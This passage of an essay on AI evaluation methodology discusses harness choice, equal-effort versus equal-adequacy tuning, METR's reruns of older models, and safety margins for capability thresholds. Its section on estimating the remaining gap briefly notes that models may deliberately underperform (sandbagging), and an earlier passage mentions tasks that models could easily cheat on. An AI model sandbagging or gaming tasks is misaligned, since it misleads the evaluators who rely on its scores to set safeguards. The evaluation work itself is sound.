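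Much of the difference between results on Vivaria and on Inspect, the newer software, is probably noise. The confidence interval for Sonnet 4.5 on Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. That interval overstates the uncertainty in the comparison, because both sets of runs used the same tasks, so METR also compared results task by task. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and harness. But on a larger set of tasks, o3 did about equally well on both, with a horizon of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The switch to Inspect doesn't seem to have distorted METR's results much overall, but when comparing two particular models, the choice of software could matter as much as the difference between the models.

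### Equal effort and equal adequacy

In practice, evaluators also tune the harness for each model. A fair comparison could then mean giving both models the same harness, budget and days of work, which is equal effort. It could also mean tuning each model until further work stops helping, which is equal adequacy. Suppose the scores develop like this:

| Days of tuning | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
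| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

When each model gets five days of testing, the measured gain is 1 point. When the models are tested equally adequately instead, their scores are 50 and 60, a gain of 10 points.

Testing each model with equal effort shows what someone with fixed resources could get from it. Equal effort is also easier to check, since anyone can count days and tokens. But the comparison can mislead when one model has benefited from earlier work that nobody counts. If a team has spent two years fitting a harness to previous models, five more days of tuning may be plenty for the older model and too little for the newer one.

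McFadyen and colleagues used roughly equal effort across models in their study of token budgets, and deliberately avoided tuning the shared harness for particular benchmarks. They acknowledge that a comparable setup doesn't guarantee full elicitation, because a protocol can limit a model's performance even with a large budget. Matching budgets over a wide range, as they recommend, can take a lot of compute because every model has to run up to the highest budget. Treating models identically also takes some judgement, since the closest match they used for reasoning effort was "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's.

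Equal adequacy comes closer to measuring the change in capability, but tuning can stop helping because the testers have run out of ideas. Testers may also stop early when a score matches their expectations and keep working when it disappoints them. This approach requires the most time with the newer model, which testers can often access for only a few days.

Sometimes an evaluator should make the effort unequal on purpose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-oss would add to the dangers already posed by models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned it to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They did not fine-tune rival open models or give them the same tools, and they warn that this understates what those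 models could do at worst.

This made gpt-oss look more advanced relative to its rivals, so it strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing risks. The same approach would have been a poor way to decide which company had the better model. Giving the newer model extra effort is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous increase, but to demonstrate progress, evaluators should give the older model at least as much effort as the newer one.

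Wallace and colleagues also caution that their scores aren't exactly comparable with those in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, because they tested a near-final checkpoint and the card used the release version. Those two documents come from the same company and cover the same model, so subtracting scores in one release's system card from scores in another's requires even more care. The checkpoint, tools, prompts and token budget may all have changed.

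### Rerunning older models

The most useful step is to rerun the previous release with the new setup. In the first example above, this gives the older model's score of 50 and shows that half of the apparent 20-point gain came from the harness. The previous release is usually public, so testers can do this before their access to the newer model begins. This requires roughly another full set of runs, plus time to check them for cheating and broken tasks.

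METR reran older models for Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It had enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228. It had also revised 53 tasks and removed 15, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR attributes the changes in time horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

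| Model | Original estimate, minutes | Revised estimate, minutes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the late-2023 GPT-4 under the original estimates and 59 times under the revised ones. The revision also increased GPT-5's lead over o3 from 47% to 77%. Without the reruns, someone might have compared o3's original 94 minutes with GPT-5's revised 214 minutes and concluded that the horizon had more than doubled.

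The revision also made recent progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR's doubling times for models released since 2024 imply growth of about tenfold a year with the original tasks and seventeenfold with the new ones. METR considers the new task set better but thinks task difficulty has probably shifted slightly, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

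Reruns become impossible once a developer withdraws a model. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the others, some were no longer available, some had been well behind the best models of their time, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 before they became unavailable, although it had to use the old software. Other evaluators could routinely run new tasks on any model that is about to be retired.

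When a rerun is impossible, an evaluator can join the old results to the new ones. METR did this for its long-run trend, combining original estimates for the three earliest models with revised estimates for later ones. The doubling time remained 196 days, which is reassuring about the long-run trend, but joining two series is risky when comparing neighbouring releases. METR's revisions ranged from a 57% decrease to a 55% increase, so an evaluator has no single correction to apply to a model that was not rerun.

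A model can also change while keeping its name. In the GAIA study, Starace used dated versions of models whose names might otherwise point to different versions over time, but could not do this for Google's Gemini preview. Evaluators can check for changes by repeating a small set of tasks every few weeks, but small checks miss a lot. With a success rate near 50% and 100 runs each time, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs each time, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

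### Changes in analysis and in the tasks

Some revisions don't require new runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If it lowers two recent models' horizons by 20% each, the ratio between them stays the same. But comparing the older model's uncorrected horizon with the newer model's corrected one would make a doubling look like a 60% increase. Evaluators who keep the result of every run can avoid this mismatch by recalculating the whole series.

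METR warns that as models solve nearly all its tasks, its results become more sensitive to such choices. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how large this effect can be in a test of reasoning without a written chain of thought. Astra had reached the top of the scale on ten sets of shorter tasks, and the test had few longer ones. When the analysts added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, its estimated horizon fell from 150 minutes to about 19. This eightfold difference is about as large as the increase UK AISI measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in its own test of the same ability. Rerunning Sol would not remove the uncertainty about Astra, because that would require real tasks of the right length.

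METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes robustness checks and an appendix on diagnosing problems with time horizons. It also adds more open-ended tasks, which are harder to rerun because people have to judge the results. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR researchers judge their quality. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If the judges' standards changed during that year, the ratings aren't directly comparable. METR could test this by having the same people judge a mix of old and new submissions without knowing which model produced each one. That would take more staff time, but old submissions can be judged again even after a developer has withdrawn the model.

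### Rules and records for tuning

To test two models equally well, an evaluator needs a rule for when to stop improving the setup. The rule might be to stop once five successive changes have each added less than a point on the practice tasks. Setting the rule in advance and applying it to both models removes some of the temptation to stop at a convenient score.

Under such a rule, random variation can keep testers working on changes that do nothing. If they try ten equally good prompts on practice tasks where each score has a standard error of 4 points, the best prompt will, on average, appear about 6 points better than a typical one. METR's separate test set keeps this kind of luck out of the final result, but it doesn't prevent the wasted work. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and stop when scores level off, even though a different kind of change could still raise them. For example,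 rewording prompts would probably have done little for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 while the harness was still discarding its reasoning.

Testers should also log staff days, prompts tried, tokens used for tuning, and the exact model and harness versions. These details are easy to record during testing but hard to reconstruct later. With the log, a reader could see whether a higher score followed two days of work or twenty. To compare releases, the log must also cover the older model, including any work the team reused from earlier models.

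Staff days are becoming a worse measure of effort as AI takes over more of the work. AI wrote practically all the code for *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data. If evaluators tune harnesses the same way, a day of work in late 2026 may include far more experiments than a day in 2024. Recording the number of experiments and the computing cost would help, although neither measures how good the ideas were.

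### Estimating the remaining gap

Testers who run out of time can estimate how much higher a model's score would have been with more work. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of runs. Reviewers read 50 randomly chosen failures and decide that 15 had a cause they could fix, such as a broken tool or lost memory. If all such runs would succeed once fixed, the score would rise by 30% of the 40 points lost, or 12 points. If only half would succeed, it would rise by 6. Because the sample is small, the true share of fixable failures could plausibly be between 19% and 44%, which puts the larger estimate anywhere from 8 to 18 points.

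Reading the transcripts takes perhaps a few days, and the same people should do it for both models. They will miss problems that leave no obvious trace. For example, a model may choose a poor method because the harness never gave it a chance to plan, and a reviewer may conclude that the model isn't very good at the task. A reviewer can also mistake deliberate underperformance for a lack of ability.

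The estimate can be turned into a safety margin. If the developer has agreed to act at a score of T, it acts when

M + g ≥ T

where g is a cautious estimate of the remaining gap. With a score of 60, a margin of 18 and a threshold of 75, the developer would treat the model as having crossed the line. The cost is that it will sometimes restrict or delay a model that is below the threshold.

A margin based on past models can be too small for a new one. In METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect, time horizons changed by a factor of at most about 1.5, so a margin of that size would have covered all five models. It would not have covered a problem as serious as the lost memory on ARC-AGI-3, and no margin based on ordinary testing mistakes covers sandbagging. Margins should therefore be larger when evaluators had little time or could not read the model's reasoning. This would give developers a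 reason to offer better access, since more thorough testing could reduce the margin.

### What published papers disclose

Most academic papers don't give enough information for readers to make any of these corrections. The September 2026 version of the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor covers 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026, up from the 4,766 that Starace cites. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests. Of the abstracts for papers on models that can switch reasoning on and off, 2.2% stated which setting the researchers used. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

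The audit also compared the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was similar, at 10.85 points, in the earlier count of 4,766 papers.

That figure depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, which Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate. In the 746 papers that reported a test date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their test dates may choose newer models, so neither figure is clearly right for the literature as a whole.

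The paper also contains an example of why crossed designs are necessary. To illustrate how small disadvantages multiply, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that a weaker harness keeps 53% of a model's performance. But the comparison behind this number also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the number reflects both the harness and the model. They disclose this, and three of their other factors have the same problem.

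Researchers could use a proposed 13-item checklist to report which model they tested and how. Completing it would take very little effort, and journals could require it. The checklist would let readers see when two papers had used different setups, though it can't show whether the elicitation was good.

### Stable rankings and fixed thresholds

Ndzomga's 2026 study, which Starace summarises, found that changing the harness shifted every model's score but left their order intact across more than 70 model configurations. This might suggest that elicitation matters less. But Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, in which prompt formatting, random seeds and even hardware could change the order of the leading models.

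A study can report a stable overall ranking even when many neighbouring releases have swapped places. Suppose an evaluator ranks 20 models, and a new harness swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on. The rank correlation would still be 0.985, where 1 means identical rankings, even though all ten of those comparisons had reversed.

Rankings are enough for some decisions. If a developer has good evidence that an older model is below a danger threshold, and a thoroughly tested newer model is no more capable, the newer one should be below the threshold too. Wallace and colleagues could use this reasoning because even their fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The reasoning doesn't work for most flagship releases, because they are more capable than their predecessors and a ranking doesn't show by how much.

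Judging whether a model crosses a threshold requires an accurate score. If three models score 35, 44 and 52 with one harness and 43, 55 and 66 with another, their ranking is the same. But only one model crosses a threshold of 50 with the first harness, while two cross it with the second. The pass marks for stealth and situational awareness described earlier also require accurate scores.

Trends have a similar limitation. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time of METR's time horizons by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The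 doubling time might also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

If a model's measured horizon is 20 hours, an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the true figure between about 9 and 46 hours, a range that includes a threshold of 40 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, during which a developer may release several models. Even if the trend is accurate, the developer could still be unsure which of those models will be the first to cross the threshold.
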